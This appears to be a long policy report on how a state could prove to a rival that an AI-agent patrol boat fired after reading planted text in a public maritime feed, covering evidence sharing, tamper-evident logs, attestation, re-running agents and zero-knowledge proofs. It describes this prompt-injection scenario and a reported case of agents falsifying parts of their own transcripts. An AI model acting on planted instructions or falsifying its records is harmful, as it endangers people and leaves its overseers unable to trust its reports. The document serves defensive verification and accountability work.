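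Captain Dahl would have to notice the mistake at 02:40, under pressure and with a polished draft in front of him. Kitsch Liao told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments clearly define which decisions stay with people. A duty officer could come to rely on a draft in the same way. Dahl doesn't need drafting help, because the message has only ten short fields. He can fill them in by telephone with the operators, then read the whole message back to them before he signs it.

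## Evidence the other state can check within hours

By 02:50 State B's officer has telephoned Captain Dahl and knows that notice 1 came from State A, but not whether it is true. State A could send him much more evidence, but he has little reason to trust a file that State A put together, and the most convincing parts might also help State B's navy in a later fight. The most useful evidence is whatever State B can compare with records it already holds, such as its own radar tracks.

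### Stray drones in Latvia, Estonia and Poland

Ukraine had to explain something similar several times in 2026. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that two drones entered Latvia from Russia on 7 May and damaged four empty oil tanks. Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN quotes him as saying that an investigation had proved this, but does not quote him explaining how. A false navigation signal can misdirect a drone much as planted text can misdirect State A's boat, although nobody described these drones as AI agents.

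Estonia had better evidence of its own on 19 May. Its military was tracking a drone before it crossed the border, and a Romanian fighter shot it down at 12:14. According to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026), the Estonian military reported heavy Russian jamming and spoofing (false satellite signals), and Estonia identified the drone as Ukrainian. Ukraine apologised within about three hours. Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA on drone incident in Estonia* (2026) adds that Ukrainian experts were directly involved in investigating each case.

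Estonia's observations show interference and make it likely that the interference sent the drone off course. They are little help in determining whether Russia wanted the drone to end up in Estonia, since jamming meant only to protect a Russian port could scatter drones in the same way. Ukraine worded its explanation more carefully in October, after a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that Ukraine said Russian electronic warfare "may have" diverted the drone and offered to share relevant information.

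These governments were friends and already blamed Russia. A similar explanation was much less welcome in Poland in September 2025, when drones that Poland identified as Russian entered its airspace. European Pravda's *Belarus claims that it shot down some drones that veered off course* (2025) reported that the Belarusian chief of general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said electronic warfare had sent drones off course, and that Belarus had warned Poland and Lithuania and shot down some of the drones. His Polish counterpart confirmed the warning, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus and Poland Share Military Information Despite Worsening Political Relations*. But Poland's Council for Resilience, which advises its foreign minister on disinformation, said it was misleading to suggest that the drones had veered off course.

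Polish officials accepted the part they could confirm themselves and rejected the part that rested on someone else's word. OSW's *Weaken, divide and deter* (2025) quotes a Russian diplomat in Warsaw as calling the claim of Russian origin baseless because Poland had presented no proof. State A should expect a reception closer to the Polish one than to the Estonian one.

### Why an innocent state may refuse to open its files

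State A could let State B's engineers read everything on the boat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom accept that much openness. They model one state that might secretly build weapons and another that watches it. For a deal to last, monitoring must be likely to expose cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

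The two requirements set a minimum and a maximum for the chance of detecting a cheat. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of monitoring will satisfy both states. The maximum exists only because monitoring also reveals other information of military value. If it didn't, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. A state that refuses access to its records can look guilty even when they contain nothing incriminating.

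Limits on large warships between the world wars fared better because each navy could check the others' ships through espionage, without sending inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor alone. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest three ways to check limits on military AI: intrusive inspections, restrictions on computing hardware, and rules about features or behaviour that outsiders can observe. Only observable behaviour is likely to be much use to State B before morning.

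An incident is riskier for the honest side than the deals in Coe and Vaynman's model. They assume that monitoring never makes an innocent state look guilty, but an old order to "discourage" survey ships could easily be misread as permission to shoot. State A also can't take evidence back if relations get worse. It should therefore start with evidence State B can already see.

### "The agent was ours"

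In the first hour, State A can send boat 3's identification code and its position for every minute since 01:10. State B compares these with its radar record. The code alone proves little, because a ship's transponder broadcasts whatever its operator entered. The position record is better evidence, but anyone with a radar nearby could have recorded the same positions.

State B can ask for a test at a time it picks, such as switching off boat 3's navigation lights for ten seconds at 02:55. If the lights go out on schedule, the sender controls the boat. State A reveals almost nothing this way, provided it sends only one boat's track for one hour. A month of tracks for all eleven boats would show State B how State A patrols.

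Within a day, State B can also compare shell fragments from the survey ship's hull with a sample round from State A. Ownership should be settled by the end of the first week, though it can take longer when the owner is silent or the wreckage is poor. Latvia took six days to announce that a drone shot down on 14 August 2026 was Ukrainian, as Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικό drone κατέρριψε η Λετονία στον εναέριο χώρο της* (2026) reported. Estonian prosecutors investigated a drone that hit a power plant chimney in March for months but never established its origin, because the explosion left too little to examine. They still found no grounds to think it was a deliberate attack on Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026).

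If the agent had broken into a computer network, State A would send the network addresses the agent used, the times and the names of the accounts it entered. State B could find the same entries in its own logs. But State B could also search older logs for those addresses and discover intrusions that State A had never admitted, which would make the same proof of ownership far more damaging to State A.

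### "It has been stopped"

If the five boats leave at 03:00 at 8 knots, as promised in notice 1, State B's radar should show them four nautical miles away by 03:30. State B's ships can also listen for the radars that aim the boats' guns. If those are silent, the boats are probably not preparing to fire, though a gunner can aim without radar.

State B can't see from a distance that operators have locked the guns. It could send a small drone to photograph the barrels, if State A agrees not to shoot at it. By the end of the first day, State B will know whether any boat has turned back, and during the first week satellite pictures can show whether the boats are still in harbour.

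Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is mild here. State B learns that the boats no longer patrol a stretch of water, but it would have noticed that anyway. State A can send crewed ships to cover most of the gap while keeping them 10 nautical miles from the survey ship.

State B will find it harder to check that an attack on a network has stopped. State A can shut down the attacking addresses and report the exact minute it did so, and State B can watch the traffic stop and block the addresses itself. But the agent may have left programs behind or copied passwords for later use. State A would have to list these so that State B could remove the programs and change the passwords, and the list would expose State A's methods. State A should still send it, because otherwise State B can't know that the attack is over.

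### "No one ordered this"

To prove this claim, State A has to show that nobody gave the order. No matter how many officers deny giving it, State B can still suspect that another officer did.

In August 1940, German bombers hit central London by mistake. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides abandoned the restraint they had shown towards cities. This is an extreme case, because Britain and Germany were already at war and had little interest in each other's explanations. But it shows how much can depend on whether the other side believes that nobody ordered the attack.

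In the first hour, State B's best evidence is in its own records. A navy that plans a larger attack usually prepares for it, for instance by sending out more ships or readying aircraft. If State B detected nothing unusual before 02:10, the shot was probably not the start of a war. But a single shot to see how State B reacts needs no preparation, so the lack of unusual activity is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered it.

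On the first day, State A can replace the sweeping denial with a narrower statement that State B can partly check. It might say, "Between 01:10 and 02:10 boat 3 received three messages, at 01:12, 01:31 and 01:50, and none was an order to fire." If State B's ships were recording radio traffic, they may be able to count the transmissions even if they can't read them. If they recorded a fourth, State A would have to explain it. The drawback is that State B learns how often State A contacts its boats and how much of that traffic State B's receivers pick up.

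The boats' standing rules on when to fire would reveal even more. They could show that the shot broke State A's own rules, but State B would also learn how close its ships can come before a boat shoots. State A could show only the paragraph on unarmed ships. During the first week, it could add signed statements from everyone with authority over the boats. An order given in person would still leave no trace, so this evidence can at most increase the number of people who would have to lie to hide a secret order.

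This is where Coe and Vaynman's two limits are most likely to conflict. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that State B wants an 80% chance of catching a false denial before it relaxes. The message count gives it a 30% chance. Every order and recording from that night would give it 85%, but State A won't hand over enough to give it more than 50%, because State B would then start to learn how State A's navy gives orders. No set of files that State A is willing to hand over would satisfy State B, so someone else would have to read the fuller records.

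### "Someone else caused it"

State A has no evidence for this claim in the first hour, because its operators don't find the text until 03:00. At 04:00 it sends a hash commitment. Its boats no longer read the feed by then, so at 05:00 Commander Oster can send the text itself to State B's engineer, along with the feed's name, the notice number and the minute the notice arrived. The engineer should open the text on a computer that runs no AI system.

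He then searches State B's own saved copy of the feed. If he finds the same text timestamped before 02:10, State A can't have invented it after the shot. Estonia similarly detected the spoofing itself, which made Ukraine's explanation easier to believe.

State A could have planted the text beforehand as an excuse, so finding it doesn't prove that an adversary put it there. The text could also be missing even if State A is telling the truth, because an adversary might have sent the altered feed only to State A's boats. Other ships and the feed's operator may also have copies, and State B can ask them directly.

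Engineers can test whether the text caused the shot by running an exact copy of the agent in a simulator during the first week. They give it the same hour of input 100 times with the text and 100 times without. If it fires in 40 of the runs with the text and in none of the others, that would be strong evidence that the text made the difference. But 100 runs without a shot can't show that the agent would never fire without the text. An agent that fires in 3% of such runs still has about a 5% chance of not firing in any of 100.

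State B would want someone it trusts to watch these runs. State A can't give it a copy of the agent, because State B could then practise hijacking the boats as often as it liked. State B can try the text on its own agents, but if they ignore it, that is only weak evidence of how State A's agent would respond. Sharing the text is much less risky for State A than sharing the agent, as long as no boat reconnects to the feed before engineers have fixed the weakness.

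By the end of the week, the feed's operator may know which account submitted the notice and from which network address. Sharing these records helps State B investigate, but State A should not treat them as proof of who wrote the text, because a competent author would have used someone else's account and address.

### Why a stand-down is more convincing than a file

A state can send a persuasive file whether or not its contents are true, and an honest government may pass on a false record if its AI agents wrote it. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. Cryptographic methods can reveal later changes to a record, but they can't show that an entry was true when the agent made it.

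A stand-down, in which State A withdraws its boats and keeps them away, is a costly signal as long as the survey can continue. State A could announce that its boats will stay away for three days and that the survey ship may keep working.

The stand-down is therefore weaker evidence of State A's innocence if the survey ship has already fled. The earlier made-up figures, which reduced State B's suspicion from 50% to about 14%, assumed that a guilty State A would withdraw only 10 times in 100. But once the ship has fled, a guilty State A has what it wanted and might withdraw 50 times in 100. State B's suspicion would then fall only to about 45%.

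In November 2026, a Latvian interceptor drone chasing an intruder towards Russia destroyed itself before the border to avoid entering Russian airspace. Rzeczpospolita's *Drony wtargnęły nad Łotwę. Wojsko ustaliło, skąd pochodziły* reports that the military explained this publicly after residents heard the explosion. Latvia lost the interceptor and let the intruder go, which a country planning to strike Russia would have had little reason to do.

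A state's conduct supports its account only to the extent that a lying state would have acted differently. Belarus's warning to Poland was real and useful, but Belarus gave up little by issuing it, and the warning was compatible with a deliberate Russian incursion. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drones That Hit Poland Were Strays, Belarusian Defense Ministry Says*, a Ukrainian account with an obvious interest in the question, cited Polish SIM cards found in Russian drones two months earlier as a sign of planning. Likewise, withdrawing the boats is no evidence that an outsider planted the text.

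A stand-down could also reward State B if it planted the text to get rid of the patrols. The time limit and the crewed ships reduce that reward without weakening the signal.

### Redaction, neutral experts and a third state

State A can redact the parts of a file it wants to keep secret, but it should mark each cut with its length and the kind of material removed. State B may still suspect that State A removed the order to fire, and only someone who has read the whole file can say whether it did.

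Wijk and colleagues worked under an arrangement like this at OpenAI. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, and they stated on the first page whether it had made any undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the rest.

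The arrangement also had weaknesses that two rival states would find harder to accept. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A state's experts might similarly worry that a harsh report would keep them from being invited back.

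The investigation was also slow. Its six days of work were spread over two and a half weeks because the investigators had planned a two-day stay and returned twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. States A and B would need to choose and vet their experts before any incident, and ask them only narrow questions on the first day. It would be enough to ask whether boat 3 received an order to fire and whether its input contained the text before 02:10. The experts should come from neither country and take no files away, since Coe and Vaynman warn that inspectors may include spies.

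The two states also need an agreed way to run tests. Bessent said in November that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, The Straits Times reported. If they do, their engineers are less likely to argue about whether a simulator run was fair.

State B also has secrets to protect, because disputing State A's track may require it to reveal how well its radar detects small boats. A third state that both trust could compare State A's track with State B's radar record and report only whether they match. But the third state would learn something about both navies, and it might have written the text itself, so it should receive the tracks and message times but not the text. States A and B don't need an intermediary to share ordinary positions. Poland and Belarus warned each other directly about approaching drones while their political relations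 worsened.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that technical ways of sharing information safely matter only once both sides are open to a deal. If State B has already decided to use the shot as a pretext, better evidence won't change that decision, though it may influence the allies State B asks for support.

For the shot by boat 3, the evidence might look like this:

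| Claim | Evidence | When | How State B can check it | Cost of disclosure to State A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was ours | Boat 3's code and track, and a light test | First hour | Own radar and cameras | Very low |
| The agent was ours | A sample shell | First day | Compares it with fragments from the hull | Low |
| It has been stopped | Five boats leave at 03:00 as announced | First hour | Own radar | Low |
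| It has been stopped | The boats stay away for three days | First week | Radar and satellite pictures | Moderate, because of the gap in patrols |
| No one ordered this | No sign of wider preparations | First hour | Own surveillance records | None |
| No one ordered this | Times of the three messages to boat 3 | First day | Counts the transmissions it recorded | Moderate |
| No one ordered this | Firing rules, full orders and statements | First week | Neutral experts read them | High, even with redaction |
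| Someone else caused it | The text, its source and its arrival time | First day, from 05:00 | Searches its own copy of the feed | Moderate until the boats are fixed |
| Someone else caused it | Simulator runs with and without the text | First week | Neutral experts watch | High, and very high if State B gets the agent |
| Someone else caused it | The feed operator's account records | First week | Asks the operator directly | Low |

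## Proving that logs have not been altered

State A keeps its boats' records on its own computers, so it could edit them before showing them to anyone. Cryptography can make later editing detectable with little effort, as long as State A prepares before the incident. More demanding methods can also show which software was running, or that a particular input leads the agent to fire.

### Hash commitments

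A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

The fingerprint that State A attached to notice 2 is such a hash. State A uses it as follows:

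1. It saves the suspicious text in a file and adds 32 random bytes.
2. It computes the file's hash.
3. At 04:00 it sends the hash inside the signed notice and keeps the file.
4. At 05:00 Commander Oster sends the file, including the random bytes.
5. State B's engineer computes the hash himself and compares it with the one from 04:00.

If the two match, State A has not changed the file since 04:00. The text came from a public feed, so without the random bytes State B could hash every recent notice until one matched, and learn what State A suspected before State A chose to disclose it.

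*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, calls this an "existence and integrity proof". The proof shows that the file existed by 04:00, but the shot came at 02:10, so State A could have written the text in between. State A could also send hashes of several different files and later reveal only the file that suits it. State A should therefore number the hashes it sends, and State B should ask about any whose files have not been revealed.

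State B can use commitments too. State A claims that boat 3 received three radio messages in the hour before the shot, and State B's receivers may have counted the transmissions. If State A reveals its count first, State B could change its own to make State A look dishonest, and if State B goes first, State A could change its claim to match. To prevent this, each state sends a hash of its count and reveals the count only after both hashes have arrived. They need to include random bytes in the hashes here as well, because otherwise either state could quickly find the other's count by hashing every number from 0 to 100.

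### Revealing one entry with a hash tree

The boat's log has an entry for every message, sensor reading and action, including one suspicious text. State A wants to show a few entries without revealing the rest.

One simple way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, also numbers the entries so that a checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one. It can erase an entry's contents without breaking the chain, because the hashes stay in place. But checking a chain has to start from the beginning, which is slow for a long log.

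A hash tree is faster. Suppose the log has only four entries, and that each entry's hash is a two-digit number:

| Entry | Hash |
|---|---|
| 01:12, radio message | 14 |
| 01:31, radio message | 53 |
| 01:50, radio message | 37 |
| 02:04, maritime notice | 80 |

To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The first pair gives 42 + 371 = 413, which leaves 13. The second pair gives 111 + 560 = 671, which leaves 71. Combining 13 and 71 gives 39 + 497 = 536, so the top hash is 36. Suppose State B already has that number.

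State A now wants to show the maritime notice without revealing the radio messages. It sends the notice with two numbers, 37 and 13. State B hashes the notice and gets 80, combines 37 with 80 to get 71, and combines 13 with 71 to get 36. The result matches the top hash, so the notice was in the log when State A computed that hash.

If State A had changed the notice so that its hash became 81, State B would have computed 78 at the next level and 85 at the top. With two-digit hashes, a forger would need only about a hundred tries to find a different notice that still hashes to 36. SHA-256 has about 10 to the power of 77 possible values, far too many for this to work. Each entry also needs its own random bytes, or State B could guess a short radio message from its hash.

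Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, so State A proves that an entry is in the log by sending 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all. Doubling the number of entries adds 32 bytes to the proof.

Web browsers use certificates to check that a site is genuine, and hash trees already protect the public logs of those certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same idea to AI agents, explains that these logs offer a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. State A would need this proof for a log that grows all night.

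### Depositing the top hash before an incident

Neither a hash chain nor a hash tree protects a log from the person who runs it. State A could rewrite every entry after the shot and recompute every hash, and the new log would be internally consistent. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that a checker can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the log with a hash stored outside it.

State A should therefore send the top hash to State B every five minutes, starting long before any incident. That is 288 deposits a day, or about 9 kilobytes. The deposit at 02:05 covers the notice that arrived at 02:04. State A can't later insert a fake notice among the entries from before 02:05, because the tree would no longer produce the hash that State B holds.

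It could still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit. The boat's software should make an extra deposit whenever it readies the gun, which would shorten the period open to rewriting from minutes to seconds.

The deposits should reveal nothing about the patrols. State A can cover the whole fleet with one tree and send a hash on schedule even when every boat is in harbour. If the hashes stop, State B knows something has happened to the log computer, but it can't tell a fault from a deliberate shutdown.

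State B could later deny having received an inconvenient hash, so it should sign a receipt for each one. State A could also deposit hashes with a neutral body. State B and the neutral body would then need to compare the hashes they hold, because State A could otherwise keep two versions of the log and give each recipient the hash of a different version. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* lists trusted timestamping services and public logs as other places to put hashes. It warns that an append-only log kept by the operator still requires trust in the operator.

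Computing the hashes takes little processing time. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging tool for AI-assisted work, recorded about 44,600 events per second on a single processor core. Recording an event took 93 times as long as adding an entry to an unprotected list, but an agent that logged 100 events per second would use only about 0.2% of that capacity.

### What never reached the log

A log can pass all of these checks and still be missing an important entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident logging system, treats this problem as out of scope. The system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

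*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, but the mail server delivered four from the same account. The log can't show whether the agent sent the fourth email through a route that wasn't logged, the entry was lost from the log, or a person used the account.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. Zhao reports that a hash chain kept by the harness flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers introduced into such records, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Careful reading is a poor substitute for an outside log, since the best reader in the study noticed only half of the alterations.

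Zhao proves more generally that if a hidden violation would leave the available records unchanged, nobody can correctly conclude from those records that no violation occurred. One authenticated violation, however, is enough to disprove that claim. For example, a recorded order to fire would refute "No one ordered this", but a log without such an order can't confirm it.

Zhao's remedy is to have a second system keep its own log, such as a mail server that every message must pass through. In a company, another department can run it. State B would want the second log kept outside State A, for example by the feed's operator, a foreign satellite company that carries the boats' messages, or State B's own radio receivers. A log kept by another branch of State A's navy would not satisfy State B, because the same government commands both branches.

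### Attestation

Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software was running. It addresses any suspicion by State B that State A loaded a more aggressive version of the agent on the night of the shot.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describe how it works on current chips from Intel and NVIDIA. In outline:

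1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and issues certificates that identify the chip as genuine.
2. When the computer starts, the hardware measures the software it loads, which amounts to hashing it.
3. The chip signs a report of the measurements with a key derived from its secret.
4. A checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the expected ones.

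State A has to tell State B the expected measurement beforehand. Otherwise State B would learn only that a genuine chip ran some program. State A could use the same method to show that it was running the version of the logging software both sides had agreed on.

An agent that follows planted instructions still passes attestation, because the instructions change its behavior but not its software. Attestation is therefore evidence that nobody secretly changed the software, but it doesn't show who wrote the instructions. It also covers only the software as loaded at launch, so it doesn't record what the agent read afterward.

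The bigger problem is trust in the hardware. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and to the chip's built-in software and resistance to leaks. A Chinese officer would have to trust American companies to believe an American boat's report, and the US government would probably refuse to rely on a Chinese chip.

State A also has the boats in its own dockyard, with as much time and equipment as it likes. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large AI models, assumes that nobody taps the computer's memory connections or swaps its processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a defence against such physical attacks, but it is recent research. For now, attestation protects a customer from a dishonest cloud provider's software much better than it protects State B from a navy that owns the machine.

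### Re-running the agent

If State A recorded everything the agent read, engineers can test whether that input led to the shot by giving it to the same software and seeing whether it orders the shot again. Running the simulator with and without the text instead measures how often the agent fires.

The engineers load the exact version of the agent and feed it the recorded notices, sensor readings and replies from other systems. They also need the random seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices. They then compare the new output with the logged output.

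Computers round numbers, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can add the same numbers in different orders. The resulting tiny difference can change one word of the output, and that word then influences everything after it.

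Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the problem is mostly one of record-keeping. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour
- the way the owner split the model across several chips
- the software versions
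- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together

The exceptions were some models in compressed formats, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA's chips on ordinary processors, so a checker doesn't need the same hardware. In one test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It does not yet imitate other companies' chips or handle the design that most leading models use, in which each step activates only part of the model.

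Exact re-running also makes routine spot checks possible. If State A falsified 0.1% of its records, Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This would help State B judge whether State A is generally honest in its logs. Random checks would be unlikely to find a single altered minute, but after an incident both sides know which minute to check.

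When an exact match is impossible, approximate methods can still catch large changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares an output with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same seed. After about 300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the test ranked a heavily compressed model as more suspicious than the genuine one more than 99.9% of the time.

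Small changes to the input are harder to catch. *TensorCommitments* (2026) found that TOPLOC, an earlier method that fingerprints a model's final calculations, missed edits that swapped a name or an adjective in the prompt. The paper's own method detected such tampering better and added less than 1% overhead to running the model. A method that misses a changed name would be of little use to State B, because the dispute is about a few words in a notice.

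A re-run can reveal some omissions that hashing can't. If State A deleted a real order to fire from the log, the agent would probably not fire when engineers gave it the remaining input. State A could get around this by trying thousands of texts until one made the agent fire, then adding that text to the log. Advance deposits prevent it from adding the text after the shot.

Like the simulator runs, an exact re-run needs neutral experts, and State A might not trust them with the agent.

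### Zero-knowledge proofs

State A could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model.

State A first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After the incident, it rewrites the whole computation as a very large set of equations and commits to every intermediate result. State B then tests the equations at random points that State A could not predict when it made the commitments.

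A small example shows why a few random tests are enough. Suppose State A claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) is the same as x² + 6x + 1. The two expressions are equal only when x is 5, where both give 56. If State B picks a whole number at random from 1 to 1,000 as x, it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of catching the false claim. Real systems choose from so many values that a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

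In practice, State A's computer derives the test points by hashing its own commitments, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. The computer also mixes random numbers into its answers to keep State B from working out the weights, which makes the proof "zero-knowledge".

Until recently, these proofs took an enormous amount of computation. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites a figure of 14.3 hours for a system called VerInf to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second with the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its costs. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a second system, which proves that a model's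 computation was correct but does not fully hide the model.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
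| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead multiples are only roughly comparable, because each system's developers compared it with different software for running the model. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes of preparation for each model.

Cost is no longer the main obstacle. Suppose the boat's agent made a decision every five seconds and read 4,096 tokens each time. With Sable, proving one decision would take 92.5 seconds and cost about 6 cents. Proving all 720 decisions in the hour before the shot would take about 18.5 hours on one GPU and cost about $46. State A could prove the last few decisions in a few minutes.

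But the boat would have to run a special version of its model all the time, because both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while ordinary models use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched its top choice at every position. State A therefore can't wait for an incident and then prove what its ordinary agent did. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, so a navy that switched beforehand would have to test the new model again before letting it direct armed boats.

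Proofs can also reveal information about the model, which matters for a secret military agent. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its design, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of it. Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

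Song proposes a scheme that needs less computation and checks random samples of an ordinary model's calculations. It is designed to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, so its default settings tolerate errors in almost half of the computation. State B could hardly accept that tolerance when investigating a single shot, because the whole dispute might be about one altered word.

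An agent also does much more than run its model once. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs cover one run of the model, and that the results its tools return could still be fabricated. Song likewise excludes the truth of outside information. A proof could show that State A's model fired because it received a certain notice, without showing that the notice came from the feed.

### If State A planted the text itself

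Suppose State A wants to shoot at the survey ship and have an excuse ready. At 02:03 one of its officers, using a false name, submits a notice to the public feed. The agent reads it at 02:04 and fires at 02:10. Every method described here would support State A's story, because the log is unaltered and complete, the approved software was running, and a re-run with the notice produces the shot.

None of these methods can show that a record was true or complete when the agent made it, or who wrote the text it contains.

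Advance deposits still make a log stronger evidence of innocence, because a guilty State A would have had to prepare its excuse before the shot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that State B initially sees a 50% chance that State A is guilty, and that an innocent State A could produce a log containing the text 90% of the time. Without deposits, a guilty State A could invent such a log afterwards 80% of the time, so the log would lower State B's estimate of guilt only to about 47%. With deposits, perhaps only 20% of guilty states would have planned that far ahead, and the estimate would fall to about 18%.

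Those numbers depend on the assumption that most guilty states act on impulse. A government that planned the attack for months would also have planned the text, so the deposits would add almost nothing in that case. State B would then depend on the feed operator's account records and other evidence from outside State A.

### Which methods are ready

| Method | Ready now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
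| Hash commitments | Yes | Nothing |
| Hash trees with advance deposits | Yes | An agreed log format and someone to receive the hashes |
| Attestation | Partly | Protection against the owner's own engineers, and a chip maker both states trust |
| Exact re-running | Partly | Complete recordings, wider tests and a place where both sides accept the result |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | Whole-number military models and proofs that cover an agent's tools |

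The methods marked "yes" are old. *NovaFabric* (2026) records agents' work using signatures, timestamps and a hash tree. It describes its signing methods as established and traces linked hashes to early research on time-stamping documents. Most of the remaining work is diplomatic, since two rival navies would have to agree on what their agents record.

The rest should improve soon. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper that examines more than 20 ways to check compliance with rules on large AI systems, lists open research problems. Most of this research also concerns data centres, whose computers stay in one place and have plenty of power. A patrol boat moves, has limited power, and may lose its link to shore for hours.

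*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready. A navy will resist letting foreign inspectors aboard its boats, but it might let neutral experts examine a single log computer ashore before the patrols begin. The experts could check that the computer receives every message sent to the boats, which can't be verified with a hash.

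State A and State B could start with deposits and test them regularly. Once a month, State B would name a random minute from the past 30 days, and State A would have an hour to produce a harmless entry from that minute, along with the hashes that prove it belongs to the log. State A would learn whether its records are usable before it needs them, and State B's engineers would practice checking them.

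## Receiving a notification and reviewing the incident

State B's duty officer receives notice 1 at 02:40, half an hour after the shot. He can't establish whether the attack was deliberate, and he doesn't need to yet. His job is to stop State B's forces from firing at boats that may be harmless, without leaving those forces exposed if the notice is false.

### The first twenty minutes

At 02:41 the officer acknowledges the notice: "We have received notice 1. This does not mean that we accept it." The two governments should agree on this wording beforehand. An angry government may not want to appear to accept an excuse, but a junior officer can send this wording without asking anyone because it concedes nothing.

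He then authenticates the notice and telephones Captain Dahl, which takes until 02:50. Meanwhile a colleague passes the notice, marked "not yet confirmed", to every unit that could fire on the boats. The captain of the nearest warship needs to know where the five boats are, that State A says it has stopped them, and that they should move south-west at 03:00. He reads this back so that the colleague knows he has it.

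The colleague also has to reach aircraft crews, coastal missile batteries and whoever supervises State B's own AI agents. If one of State B's uncrewed boats has standing orders to return fire, it will follow them even if a nearby captain has read the notice, so someone has to change those orders.

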